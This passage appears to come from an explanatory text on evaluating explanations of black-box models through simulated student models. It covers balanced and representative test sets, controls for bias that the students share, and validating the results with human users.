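Including more errors changes the evaluation distribution. If a black box is right 95% of the time in practice, a test in which it is wrong half of the time does not measure how well a student would predict it in ordinary use. An evaluator can use the balanced test to compare explanations and a representative sample to estimate how often the student and the black box would agree in practice, and report both results.

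For trained students, Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging results over different student designs, amounts of training data and ways of learning from explanations. This makes a ranking less dependent on one student, but it can't correct a bias that all the students share. Two of Hong and Roth's comparisons help with shared bias. Comparing explanations with randomly chosen text shows how much any additional text would help, and comparing them with another model's explanations shows how much of the gain doesn't depend on the black box being explained.

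These controls cannot establish that people would benefit from the same explanations, because a student model may use information that a person would miss or find too tedious to work out. Pruthi and colleagues advise checking the results with the intended users where possible. If there is only enough money for a small study, a simulated user can help researchers choose two or three explanations to test alongside a control group that sees none.
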